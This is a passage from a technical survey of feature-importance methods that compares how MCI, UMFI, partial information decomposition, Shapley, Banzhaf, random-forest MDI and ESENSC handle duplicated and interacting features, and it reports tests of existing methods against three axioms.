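The objection is that a cause doesn't matter less because someone measured it twice. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* illustrates this with three independent yes-or-no features, where $Y$ is yes if the first is yes and at least one of the other two is. With mutual information in bits as the value function, the Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After adding three copies of the first feature, each of its four columns scores 0.15 and the other two features score 0.18. So if a scientist suspects one biological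 mechanism and measures four proteins that it controls, the proteins end up at the bottom of the ranking *because* the scientist suspected them. (With three columns instead of four, they would still lead, at 0.20 each.)

The common-knowledge defence explains the scores of 1/2 and 1/3 in the identical-feature example, but it fits the XOR coins less well. Recording one coin twice leaves both coins as necessary as before, yet the two copies together get a third less credit than the single coin did. This makes sense for people dividing a profit, where a member whom others can replace has less bargaining power, but it makes little sense as a statement about what determines $Y$.

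### Scoring by the largest gain

Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI) is a score designed for the scientist in this example. As explained earlier, it is a feature's largest gain over all sets. It follows from three axioms:

- **Marginal contribution:** a feature scores at least its leave-one-out score.
- **Elimination:** removing other features never raises a feature's score.
- **Minimalism:** among all the scores that meet the first two axioms, choose the smallest.

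To see why these axioms lead to the largest gain, suppose feature $i$ adds the most when it joins the set $S$. Remove every feature except $i$ and the members of $S$. In this smaller dataset, the largest gain is $i$'s leave-one-out score, so $i$ must score at least that much. By the elimination axiom, its score in the full dataset can't be lower. The largest gain meets the first two axioms, so it is the smallest score that does.

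Copying a feature leaves every MCI score unchanged. A set that contains the copy has the same value as one that contains the original, so the copy creates no new gains. In the protein example, the scores stay at 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 bits however many copies there are.

MCI gives a score of 1 to each of the two identical features and each of the two XOR coins, so it violates sum-to-total and full information. The scores never sum to less than the total, because the gains from adding features in any order sum to the total and each feature's score is its largest possible gain. MCI satisfies both directions of null-independence if adding features never lowers $v$. It also gives every fully informative feature a score of 1, as users expect, but a score of 1 doesn't show that a feature is fully informative, because an XOR coin gets the same score.

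The paper tested MCI on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients. Adding three copies of the top-ranked gene left MCI's top five unchanged, while under the Shapley value the gene in third place moved to first. MCI was also better at ranking genes with known links to breast cancer near the top. But scoring each gene by its value alone ranked the known genes almost as well and was affected even less by the copies, so this test provides little evidence about features that work only in combination.

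### Removing the overlap first

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) identifies three weaknesses of MCI. It needs a model for every set of features, it understates the importance of features that both overlap and interact, and it can credit features unrelated to the target. For the last point, the paper cites a proof in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022). In the wheelchair example, the wheelchair's weight is independent of the patient's weight, yet its MCI score is 1/2, the gain from adding it to the scale reading.

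Their alternative, UMFI, scores feature $i$ in two steps:

1. Transform the dataset into a version $\hat{S}_i$ that is independent of feature $i$ but, together with $i$, keeps all the information about $Y$.
2. Score the feature by its gain on joining that version, $v(\hat{S}_i \cup \{i\}) - v(\hat{S}_i)$.

To score the wheelchair's weight, the first step subtracts it from the scale reading. This leaves the patient's weight, so the wheelchair's weight adds nothing and scores 0. When two features are identical, the first step for either one leaves nothing of the other, so the feature being scored adds 1.

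UMFI keeps the elimination axiom and requires that redundant features leave the other scores unchanged. Its third axiom, "blood relation", gives a feature a positive score if and only if it causes the target, results from it or shares a cause with it. Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI satisfies all three for normally distributed data, with mutual information as the value function and no causal effects that cancel out. If $v$ is the share of variance instead, a feature's score for such data is just the value of $v$ for that feature alone, so UMFI differs from this much simpler method only with another value function or a nonlinear relationship.

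The definition also allows more than one score for the same feature. For the first XOR coin, $\hat{S}_1$ can be the second coin, which gives a score of 1. It can also be the exclusive-or of the two coins, which is independent of the first coin and keeps all the information. That variable is $Y$ itself, so the first coin would add nothing and score 0. The software avoids this by transforming each of the other features separately, which leaves the second coin unchanged and gives both coins a score of 1.

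In simulations, UMFI detected an interaction between two correlated features that MCI missed. After the values of 40 genes in the breast cancer data were shuffled to make them useless, MCI gave all 40 a nonzero median score. UMFI gave a median score of zero to 39 with one transformation method and 31 with another. UMFI could handle at least 3,000 features in an hour, compared with 19 for exact MCI, but its scores varied more between runs. On a hydrology dataset with more overlap between features, neither transformation made the features fully independent.

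### Scoring groups

When two columns record the same thing, an analyst can treat them as one. Grouping the two copies of coin 1 restores the scores of 1/2 for the pair and 1/2 for coin 2. All three axioms then hold for the groups, but the two copies no longer have separate scores.

Most overlapping features are similar rather than identical, so it is hard to decide which ones count as copies. To avoid a single cutoff, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, then the next, and plotting the group's leave-one-out score at each step. For one of two identical features, the plot starts at 0 and jumps to 1 when the copy is added, so the analyst can see that the information matters and which other feature contains it.

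### Separating overlap from synergy

The Shapley value and MCI both give the identical features the same scores as the XOR coins. *Partial information decomposition* distinguishes them by replacing the single score with several. For two features, it divides their information about $Y$ into a redundant part that either feature provides, a unique part for each feature, and a synergistic part that only the pair provides:

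$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1;Y) &= \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Red} \\
I(X_2;Y) &= \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Red} \\
I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Syn}
\end{aligned}$$

The whole bit is redundant for the identical features and synergistic for the XOR coins. The parts add up to the total, so sum-to-total still holds, but the total is no longer a sum of one score per feature.

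With mutual information as the value function, the equations also show what the other scores measure when there are two features:

| Score of feature $i$ | In terms of the parts |
|---|---|
| Value alone | $\mathrm{Un}_i + \mathrm{Red}$ |
| Leave-one-out | $\mathrm{Un}_i + \mathrm{Syn}$ |
| Shapley value | $\mathrm{Un}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Syn})$ |
| Largest gain (MCI) | $\mathrm{Un}_i + \max(\mathrm{Red}, \mathrm{Syn})$ |
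| Smallest gain (*MinShap*) | $\mathrm{Un}_i + \min(\mathrm{Red}, \mathrm{Syn})$ |

The Shapley value and MCI treat redundancy and synergy alike, so exchanging the two leaves their scores unchanged.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work out how much the unknowns can still vary if none may be negative. They can't vary at all for the identical features or the XOR coins. But suppose $Y$ is 1 only when two fair coins both land heads. Each coin alone then gives 0.311 bits, and the redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311. As the redundancy rises across that range, the share of each coin's 0.311 bits that is unique to it falls from all to none. The scores in the table don't depend on which value is chosen, because they use only the three measured quantities.

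The difficulties grow with more features. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) describes parts such as the information that one feature shares with the *combination* of two others, as when a dataset contains both XOR coins and their exclusive-or. Van Santen and colleagues also recount an earlier proof that, with three or more features, the usual axioms for redundancy are incompatible with requiring both that every part be nonnegative and that redundancy equal the features' mutual information when the target is a record of those features.

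A simpler method, Hi-Fi, gives each feature three numbers: a unique, a redundant and a synergistic part. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) applies it to prediction accuracy, and Van Santen and colleagues study a version that uses mutual information. The unique part is the feature's smallest gain, the redundant part is its value alone minus its smallest gain, and the synergistic part is its largest gain minus its value alone. In the information version, the three parts add up to the MCI score, so they show why that score is high. For example, the score of 1 is entirely redundant for an identical feature and entirely synergistic for an XOR coin.

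### Correcting for correlation

Another approach, proposed by Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, is to use the leave-one-out score that a feature would have if it were independent of the others but the relationship between the features and $Y$ stayed the same. In their later version, they divide this score by the feature's variance, so in a linear model the result is the squared coefficient $\beta_i^2$, whatever the correlations.

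Each XOR coin scores 1 because the coins are already independent. For identical features, the data don't determine the score. The formulas $Y = X_1$, $Y = X_2$ and $Y = (X_1 + X_2)/2$ fit equally well, but they give $X_1$ scores of 1, 0 and 1/4. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it is better to admit that the importance of one copy can't be estimated than to report 0 or $1/k$.

Features that are similar but not identical cause a practical problem, because the method requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur. In one simulation, where another feature was close to three times the square of the feature of interest, the estimates were much too low. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend, as a compromise, dividing the ordinary leave-one-out score by the variance that remains in the feature once the others are known. This also gives $\beta_i^2$ in a linear model, but for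 exact copies it is zero divided by zero.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026; first released in 2025) converts the features into independent hidden variables and scores those. It then passes each hidden variable's score back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each feature responds to that variable. The final scores show which features carry the predictive signal, but Du and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable.

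In Du and colleagues' example with two identical features, one hidden variable equals the shared value and the other is unrelated noise. Each feature then gets credit for all the explained variance, a share of 1. But the features can be converted to hidden variables in more than one way. For normally distributed features and a linear model, their method reproduces a 1993 breakdown of $R^2$ that adds up to the total. If $Y = X_1$ and the correlation with $X_2$ is $\rho$, that breakdown gives $1 - \rho^2/2$ and $\rho^2/2$, the same as the Shapley values, so the scores approach 1/2 each as the features become identical. Whether copies split the credit or each get all of it therefore depends on the choice of hidden variables. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice changes what the score measures. Interactions also affect the sum. If the XOR coins themselves are the hidden variables,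 each scores 1, so the total exceeds 1.

| Method | Identical features | XOR coins | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Sum-to-total and full information |
| UMFI | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | The same, and the stronger form of null-independence |
| Decorrelated leave-one-out | Undetermined | 1 and 1 | The same as UMFI |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | 1 and 1, or 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | Sum-to-total and full information in general; guarantees zero only for useless features that are independent of the rest |
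| Grouping | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | No axiom, but no scores within a group |
| Partial information decomposition | All redundant | All synergistic | No axiom for the parts, but no single score per feature |

### When both copies get zero

The minimal axiom gives zero to any feature that is conditionally independent of the target given all the others, so two identical features both score zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. If the assumption fails, they suggest removing repeated features first or choosing one representative of each group.

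The assumption handles exact copies but not near-copies. If $Y = X_1$ and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $X_1$, the assumption holds, but the leave-one-out scores are about 0.02 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. These scores are correct for deciding which column to drop, but a reader who takes them as a measure of how well each feature predicts $Y$ would miss two excellent predictors.

### No stable ranking from single models

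Overlap also makes rankings unstable. When two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another run a model that relies on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can meet three conditions:

- **Faithful:** if a model's scores put feature $j$ above feature $k$, so does the ranking.
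- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

Here, "complete" means that the ranking contains no ties. The word is also a common name for the sum-to-total axiom, but that meaning is unrelated.

The proof assumes that two models $f$ and $f'$ score features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$. A stable ranking puts $j$ first for both models. But one of the models scores $k$ higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

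The first two conditions, as worded, already conflict. Faithfulness to $f$ requires ranking $j$ above $k$, faithfulness to $f'$ requires the reverse, and a stable ranking can't do both. Allowing ties doesn't help, because a tie fails to put $j$ above $k$ when $f$ does. Completeness matters only if faithfulness is weakened to mean that a ranking may never *reverse* a model's order. A tie is then acceptable, so giving up completeness resolves the conflict.

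How widely the theorem applies depends on whether models disagree about which feature ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues show that they can when the two features play symmetric roles in the data, because swapping the features in a model produces an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. Correlation alone isn't enough, since if $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is only moderately correlated with $X_1$, every well-trained model can rank $X_1$ first. Unstable rankings are still common in practice, and Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

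Their remedy is to train many models, at least 25 for reliable results, and average each feature's SHAP importance across them. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal averages, which the analyst reports as a tie. This conflict doesn't arise for scores computed from the data alone, because they don't change from one trained model to the next. The Shapley value with the BP dependency, for instance, gives two identical features exactly the same score.

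## Which scores satisfy all three axioms

The three axioms don't require identical features to get equal scores. A rule that gives one of two identical features 0.9 and the other 0.1 satisfies all three axioms, just as the Shapley value does.

When the value function is the BP dependency, mutual information divided by entropy, or the share of variance, full information follows from sum-to-total. To satisfy all three axioms, a score then only has to add up to the total and give null-independent features zero, and many scores do both.

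### Averages over orders

Any probability distribution over the orders in which features join produces scores that add up to the total, and these scores form the Weber set. The set is named after Weber, whose *Probabilistic values for games* (1988) examines what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. Every score in the set also gives null-independent features zero, because such a feature adds nothing in any order.

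In the XOR example, the coin that joins second gets all the credit. If coin 1 joins second with probability $p$, the scores are $p$ and $1-p$, so the axioms allow every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

The stronger form of null-independence rules out some of these scores. Suppose a dataset contains both XOR coins and a third column that records $Y$ itself. Coin 1 contributes information about $Y$ only if it is added after coin 2 and before the third column, so its score is the probability of that order.

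| Orders used | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Answer column |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally often (Shapley) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Only coin 1, coin 2, answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin 1 and the answer always adjacent | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

All three rows satisfy the three axioms, but only the first gives every useful feature a nonzero score. To guarantee this in general, there must be a positive chance, for every feature $i$ and every set $S$ of other features, that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, this requires all six orders, but with four, 12 well-chosen orders out of 24 are enough.

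The last row is an example of the *Owen value*, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Naudot and colleagues describe it as a Shapley value in two stages, first between groups of features and then within each group. Unlike the group scores described earlier, it gives each feature in a group its own score. If a dataset records coin 1 of the XOR example twice and the analyst groups the copies, the Owen value gives 1/4 to each copy and 1/2 to coin 2. However, a feature can score zero because the grouping rules out the one point at which adding it would help, as happens to coin 2 in the table.

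### Shares of each joint gain

Another way to build such scores starts from the Harsanyi dividends, which measure what each set adds beyond its subsets. Let $d(T)$ be the dividend of the set $T$, and let $\lambda_i(T)$ be the share of it that goes to feature $i$. The shares can't be negative, and the shares of each set's members add up to 1. The scores are then

$$s_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \lambda_i(T)\, d(T).$$

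The dividends of all nonempty sets add up to the total, so the scores do too. A player is null exactly when every set containing that player has a dividend of zero (Dehez, 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*), so null-independent features score zero. The resulting scores form the *Harsanyi set*. In the XOR example, only the pair has a nonzero dividend, so the possible scores are again $p$ and $1-p$.

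The Harsanyi set contains the Weber set. When a feature joins, its gain is the sum of the dividends of the sets it completes. Averaging over orders therefore gives feature $i$ a share of $d(T)$ equal to the probability that $i$ joins last among the members of $T$.

With three or more features, some divisions of the dividends don't correspond to any probabilities over orders. Take three identical features that each determine $Y$. Each has a dividend of 1, each pair has a dividend of −1 to cancel the double counting, and the triple has a dividend of 1. Suppose feature 1 takes 80% of the dividend of each of its pairs and 20% of the triple's. Its score is

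$$1 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0.2 = -0.4 .$$

If the other two share the rest equally, they get 0.7 each, and the sum is still 1. No random order could produce these shares, because a feature that comes after feature 2 in 80% of cases and after feature 3 in 80% must come after both in at least 60%. *Characterizations of the Random Order Values by Harsanyi Payoff Vectors* (Derks, Laan and Vasil'ev, 2006) identifies the condition on the shares that rules out such cases.

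So even if adding a feature never lowers $v$, a Harsanyi score can be negative, or its terms can cancel to zero. With shares of 60%, 60% and 20%, feature 1 would score $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.2 = 0$, although it is a perfect predictor. The Harsanyi scores that are zero only for null-independent features, for every $v$ that never falls when a feature is added, are the averages over orders that meet the condition above.

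### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one score satisfies sum-to-total, null-independence, linearity and *symmetry* for every value function. Symmetry requires two features to have equal scores if adding either one to any set that contains neither changes $v$ by the same amount. Linearity means, as before, that the scores for a sum of value functions are the sums of the scores for each, and here it also covers weighted sums.

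Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which uses *unanimity games*. These are value functions $u_T$ that equal 1 for sets containing all of $T$ and 0 for other sets. If the features are fair coins and $Y$ records whether the number of heads among the coins in $T$ is odd, the value function is $u_T$.

1. In $u_T$, every feature outside $T$ is null-independent and gets zero.
2. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. These add up to 1, so each is $1/|T|$.
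3. Every value function with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weight of $u_T$ is the dividend $d(T)$.
4. By linearity, the score of feature $i$ must be the sum of $d(T)/|T|$ over all sets $T$ that contain it.

For the coins with the answer column, the dividend is 1 for the answer, 1 for the pair of coins, and −1 for all three features together. So each coin gets $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$, and the answer gets $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, as in the table.

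The same proof shows what happens without symmetry. Step 2 then allows any division of the 1 among the members of $T$, and linearity carries that division over to every value function. Adding requirements one at a time to sum-to-total and null-independence gives this sequence:

| Requirement added | Scores that remain |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Any division of each dividend, including negative shares |
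| No negative scores if no dividend is negative | Harsanyi set |
| No negative scores if $v$ never falls | Weber set |
| Symmetry | Shapley value |

### Do symmetry and linearity make sense for features?

Symmetry is reasonable if the analyst knows nothing about the features beyond $v$, because the analyst then has no reason to favor one of two features that are interchangeable in $v$. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that equal weights on all orders are the maximum-entropy choice, which assumes the least about the order.

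Analysts often do know more. If one column is a thermometer reading and another is an automatic copy of it, an analyst could reasonably put the original first and give it all the credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Frye and co-authors to choose the orders according to known causes. In the earlier causal chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, where each step adds noise with variance 1, adding causes before their effects gives each feature a score of 1, equal to the new variation that enters at its step. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, which have no such simple interpretation. But this approach requires knowing the causal order, and a single order can give useful features a score of zero.

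Linearity makes sense when value functions are added or averaged. If a model's output is the average of two other models' outputs, its SHAP scores are the averages of theirs. If an analyst adds the losses from two prediction tasks, the scores for the combined loss are the sums of the scores for each task.

Linearity is harder to justify for a single dataset. For example, it ties the division of overlap to the division of joint gains. A Harsanyi score that gives 90% of the credit to feature 1 in the XOR example must give it only 10% in the identical-feature example, because the pair's dividend is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. An analyst who trusts one instrument more than another might want to favor it in both cases, but a linear score can't do that.

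A better argument doesn't need linearity. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 1985 theorem by Young, who replaced linearity with *strong monotonicity*. This condition, which also appears in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, requires that a feature's score never fall when all its gains rise or stay the same. Only the Shapley value satisfies sum-to-total, symmetry and strong monotonicity, and null-independence follows from these three conditions.

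Strong monotonicity implies that a feature's score depends only on its own gains. An equal split among all features that aren't null-independent violates this, since a feature's score rises when another feature becomes useless. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, proves a version without symmetry. With three or more features, scores must be averages over orders if they add up to the total, give null-independent features zero, depend only on each feature's own gains, and never fall when only sets containing the feature become more valuable.

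This is a stronger case for the Shapley value than linearity provides, but not everyone has to accept it. Proportional marginal effects also violate strong monotonicity, because their weights depend on the other features. Those same weights let them give zero to an unused feature.

### The selector dataset

Pries and colleagues include a dataset that they think has one natural answer. A random selector picks feature 1 with probability $p$ and feature 2 otherwise. Each feature contains a fair random bit and records which feature the selector picked. The target is the bit of the picked feature.

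Someone who sees only $X_1$ learns $Y$ with probability $p$ and otherwise learns that this feature is of no use. In the first case, the probabilities of the two outcomes go from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1 and 0, a total change of 1. In the second they don't change. The average shift is therefore $p$, and the largest possible shift is 1, so $v(\{1\}) = p$. In the same way, $v(\{2\}) = 1-p$. Together the features determine $Y$, so

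$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (1-p)\big] = p, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 - p .$$

The dataset is a good check on a method's implementation but a weak test of its rule for dividing credit. Each feature adds the same amount whether it joins first or second, so the pair's dividend is zero. Every score in the Weber and Harsanyi sets therefore gives $p$ and $1-p$, as do leave-one-out and the value of each feature alone. The dataset doesn't distinguish the three value functions either, since mutual information divided by entropy and the share of variance also give $p$ and $1-p$.

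The result does depend on the features recording the selector's choice. If they contain only the random bits, the scores for $p = 0.7$ change:

| | BP dependency | Mutual information / entropy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice recorded: $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Choice not recorded: $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.49, 0.09 |

In the second row, $Y$ still comes from feature 1 70% of the time, but no column records when it does. The features therefore no longer determine $Y$, and the totals fall below 1 by an amount that depends on the value function.

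### Importances from random forests

The *mean decrease of impurity* (MDI), a widely used score for random forests, turned out to be a Shapley value. Each tree in a random forest splits the data by one feature at a time. MDI credits each feature with the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ at every split that uses it, weighted by the fraction of rows that reach the split. The score had little theory behind it until *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) worked out what it measures in an idealized case.

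They assume that all variables are categorical, that entropy measures the uncertainty, and that both the data and the number of trees are unlimited. The trees are *totally randomized*: each split uses a random feature not yet used on that branch, with one new branch for every value of the feature, until every feature has appeared. They prove three results:

- The importance of $X_i$ is a weighted sum of $I(X_i; Y \mid X_S)$, the information that it adds to each set $S$ of other features.
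- The importances add up to $I(X_1, \dots, X_n; Y)$, the information that all the features together give about $Y$.
- A feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant in the sense of the 1994 definition, so that it adds no information to any set.

The importances are linked to the Shapley value because the features along a branch appear in a uniformly random order. The chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $X_i$ is the Shapley weight of $S$, and the average drop in entropy at that point is the gain in mutual information. Sutera and colleagues compared the two formulas in 2021 and proved that the importances are the Shapley values of mutual information. Dividing them by the entropy of $Y$ scales them to between 0 and 1, and they then satisfy all three axioms, including the stronger form of null-independence.

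Louppe and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a seven-segment digital display. The target is a random digit from 0 to 9, and each feature records whether one segment is lit. The segments determine the digit, so the importances add up to its entropy, $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. The lower-left segment scores highest, with 0.66 bits, or 20% of the total. The lower-right segment scores lowest, with 0.22 bits, or 7%, because it is lit for every digit except 2.

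At each split, an ordinary random forest draws $K$ features at random and uses the best one, rather than choosing purely at random. The importances still add up to the same total if the trees are fully grown, because the uncertainty at the top of a tree minus the uncertainty left at the bottom doesn't depend on the splits in between. Irrelevant features still get zero, since splitting on them never reduces uncertainty. So the three axioms hold for any $K$, but the stronger form of null-independence fails if $K$ is above 1.

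Suppose $X_1$ determines $Y$ and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$. Totally randomized trees give each about half the credit. If the trees always split on the better of the two, $X_1$ comes first every time and $X_2$ scores zero. Now add a column of pure noise and draw two of the three features at each split. The first draw leaves out $X_1$ a third of the time, and the tree then splits on $X_2$ first, so $X_2$'s score rises to about a third of the total. A noise column would leave the Shapley values of the other features unchanged.

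Sutera and colleagues also prove that symmetry can fail when $K$ is above 1. They still think larger values of $K$ can be sensible with limited data, because the trees then use their few splits on the most promising features. The theorems don't fully apply to standard software, which usually splits each node in two instead of creating a branch for every value.

Averaging absolute SHAP scores over a dataset breaks the sum-to-total property. Sutera and colleagues avoid this problem by following each row down the trees and recording how much the uncertainty falls or rises at each split. These local scores can be negative, but their plain average over the training rows is exactly the global score, so absolute values aren't needed.

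### The Banzhaf value

Of Shapley's four axioms, the Banzhaf value fails only sum-to-total. It gives each member of $T$ a fraction $1/2^{|T|-1}$ of the dividend $d(T)$, where the Shapley value gives $1/|T|$. The two fractions are equal for single features and pairs, but the Banzhaf value gives each member of a triple only 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the dividend unassigned. Since dividends can be negative, the scores can also add up to more than the total. For the XOR coins with the answer column, the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 5/4 instead of 1.

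Dividing these values by 5/4 gives 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. If adding a feature never lowers $v$ and the total is positive, rescaled Banzhaf values satisfy all three axioms, the stronger form of null-independence, and symmetry. Shapley's theorem excludes them only because rescaling breaks linearity. Rescaling can fail when adding a feature lowers $v$ for some sets. In one example from Naudot and colleagues, the total is zero and the Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so no positive multiplier makes them add up to the total.

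Measures based on the Banzhaf value are still useful for questions that don't involve shares. A 2015 measure counts how often changing one feature changes a classifier's output, and *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, 2025) extends it to groups of dependent features. Such a count can rank features without adding up to a total.

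### The cost of exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require evaluating $2^n$ sets of features. With 30 features, that is about a billion sets, and each may need a new model or a new estimate of probabilities. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Tree models are an exception, because TreeSHAP uses their structure to compute exact SHAP scores in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the depth squared, though only for two particular ways of filling in missing features.

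The usual alternative is to sample orders at random and average the results. One order of 30 features requires 31 values of $v$, so 1,000 orders require at most 31,000. The average belongs to the Weber set, however few orders it uses. It therefore satisfies sum-to-total and null-independence exactly, provided that the values of $v$ are exact and don't change between orders, and sampling error affects only how the method divides the credit among the features.

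That error can be large compared with a small score. In the earlier example with 20 coins, where the target records whether the number of heads is odd, each order gives all the credit to its last coin. With 100 sampled orders, each coin's estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, while its true value is 0.05, and at least one coin has roughly a 10% chance of getting zero. Sampled scores therefore don't always satisfy symmetry or the stronger form of null-independence.

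### ESENSC: a cheaper rule

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose a rule that needs only $2n + 2$ values of $v$, or 62 for 30 features. It involves no sampling and uses only the empty set, single features, the full set, and the full set with one feature missing. The name combines the abbreviations of two older rules from game theory, "equal surplus" and "egalitarian nonseparable contribution". It works as follows:

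1. Average each feature's value alone and its leave-one-out score: $b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big]$.
2. Give zero to every feature for which both of those quantities are zero.
3. Divide the difference between the total and the sum of the $b_i$ equally among the remaining features.

For the causal chain, the first step gives 1/2, 1 and 2, which add up to 3.5, but the total is 3. Subtracting 1/6 from each gives 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, which are the Shapley values. The two rules always agree if no set of three or more features has a nonzero dividend.

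Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on neural networks and boosted trees that predict California house prices. With up to 16 features, few enough to compute exact SHAP scores for comparison, ESENSC was consistently close to those scores and did better than Kernel SHAP. Its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of features, up to 512.

They also prove a counterpart to Shapley's theorem. With four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that meets five axioms. The Shapley value meets four of them, including sum-to-total and null-independence. The fifth allows the scores to depend on at most $2n+2$ of the values of $v$. The user gains speed by giving up any information about sets of intermediate size.

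The loss matters when features help only in such sets. With the answer column present, neither XOR coin has any value alone, and removing either one from the full set loses nothing, so ESENSC gives each coin 0 and the answer column 1. It therefore fails the stronger form of null-independence. A small change in the data can also change the scores a lot. If both coins are very slightly unfair, each reveals a little about $Y$, so step 2 excludes neither, and the scores change to about 1/6 for each coin and 2/3 for the answer column.

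The same jump can give credit to noise. If an analyst estimates $v$ from a sample, a random column almost never has an estimated value of exactly zero. A random column added to this dataset would get an equal part of the remainder, a score of about 1/8. Hiraki and colleagues designed the rule to explain trained models, where this is less of a problem because an input that the model ignores has a worth of exactly zero.

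For some datasets, ESENSC gives no scores. If each XOR coin appears in two columns, no column has any value alone, and removing any one column doesn't reduce the total. Step 2 therefore excludes all four columns, even though together they determine the target, so no feature is left to receive the total of 1. The Shapley value gives each column 1/4.

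## Tests of existing methods against the axioms

A single dataset can show that a score violates an axiom, while showing that the score satisfies it requires a proof covering every dataset. Pries and colleagues looked for such violations in existing methods. They collected 196 methods and combined many of them with several prediction models, which gave 468 versions, including their own BP score. They then ran every version on 28 small datasets with known answers.

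| Datasets | Number | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits of a number from 0 to 7, some with copies or columns that reveal the number | 5 | 1 |
| Random bits unrelated to the target | 2 | 0 |
| Coarser and finer bins of a target with 1,000 values | 3 | 1 |
| One, two or three features that each determine the target | 3 | 1 |
| XOR coins, alone or with a copy or a noise column | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR coin without the other | 1 | 0 |
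| The selector dataset, for 11 values of $p$ | 11 | 1 |

Pries and colleagues included each combination of values exactly as often as its probability requires, instead of drawing rows at random, so noise features can't look informative by chance. Most datasets have 1,000 rows. The two with random bits have 2,000, because three bits and a binary target have 16 combinations, and 1,000 isn't divisible by 16. Every method ran with its default settings and a one-hour limit per dataset. The tolerance was 0.01, so a score of 0.01 counted as zero.

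### The results

Eight of the 18 tests relate most directly to the axioms. Some versions crashed or ran out of time, so the rows don't all add up to 468.

| Requirement | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the correct total | 1 | 466 |
| The sum stays the same when a new feature adds no information | 92 | 369 |
| Null-independent features get zero | 283 | 184 |
| No other feature gets zero | 97 | 370 |
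| A sole informative feature gets 1 and two noise features get 0 | 31 | 413 |
| No feature outranks a fully informative one | 141 | 326 |
| Each XOR coin gets 1/2, with or without a noise column | 13 | 421 |
| The selector features get $p$ and $1-p$ | 5 | 459 |

The BP score passed all 18 tests, as its proofs guarantee. The best of the others passed 11, and 424 versions failed more than half.

The test in the first row covers sum-to-total only at the extremes, because the correct total is 1 in 25 datasets and 0 in the other three. It checks full information and whether useless features get a total of zero, but not whether the scores add up correctly when the features are worth something in between, such as 0.4.

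### Why particular methods failed

Three random forest scores had the correct sum on every dataset where the total should have been 1 and failed only where it should have been 0. Two of them come from scikit-learn, a Python library that rescales forest importances to add up to 1. Each tree trains on a random resample of the rows, where noise can look slightly informative, and rescaling scales up the resulting small importances to a total of 1. The correct sums on the other datasets are weak evidence because rescaling produces them automatically. Rescaling also keeps the sum stable when a feature is added, so a method that rescales passes the second test too.

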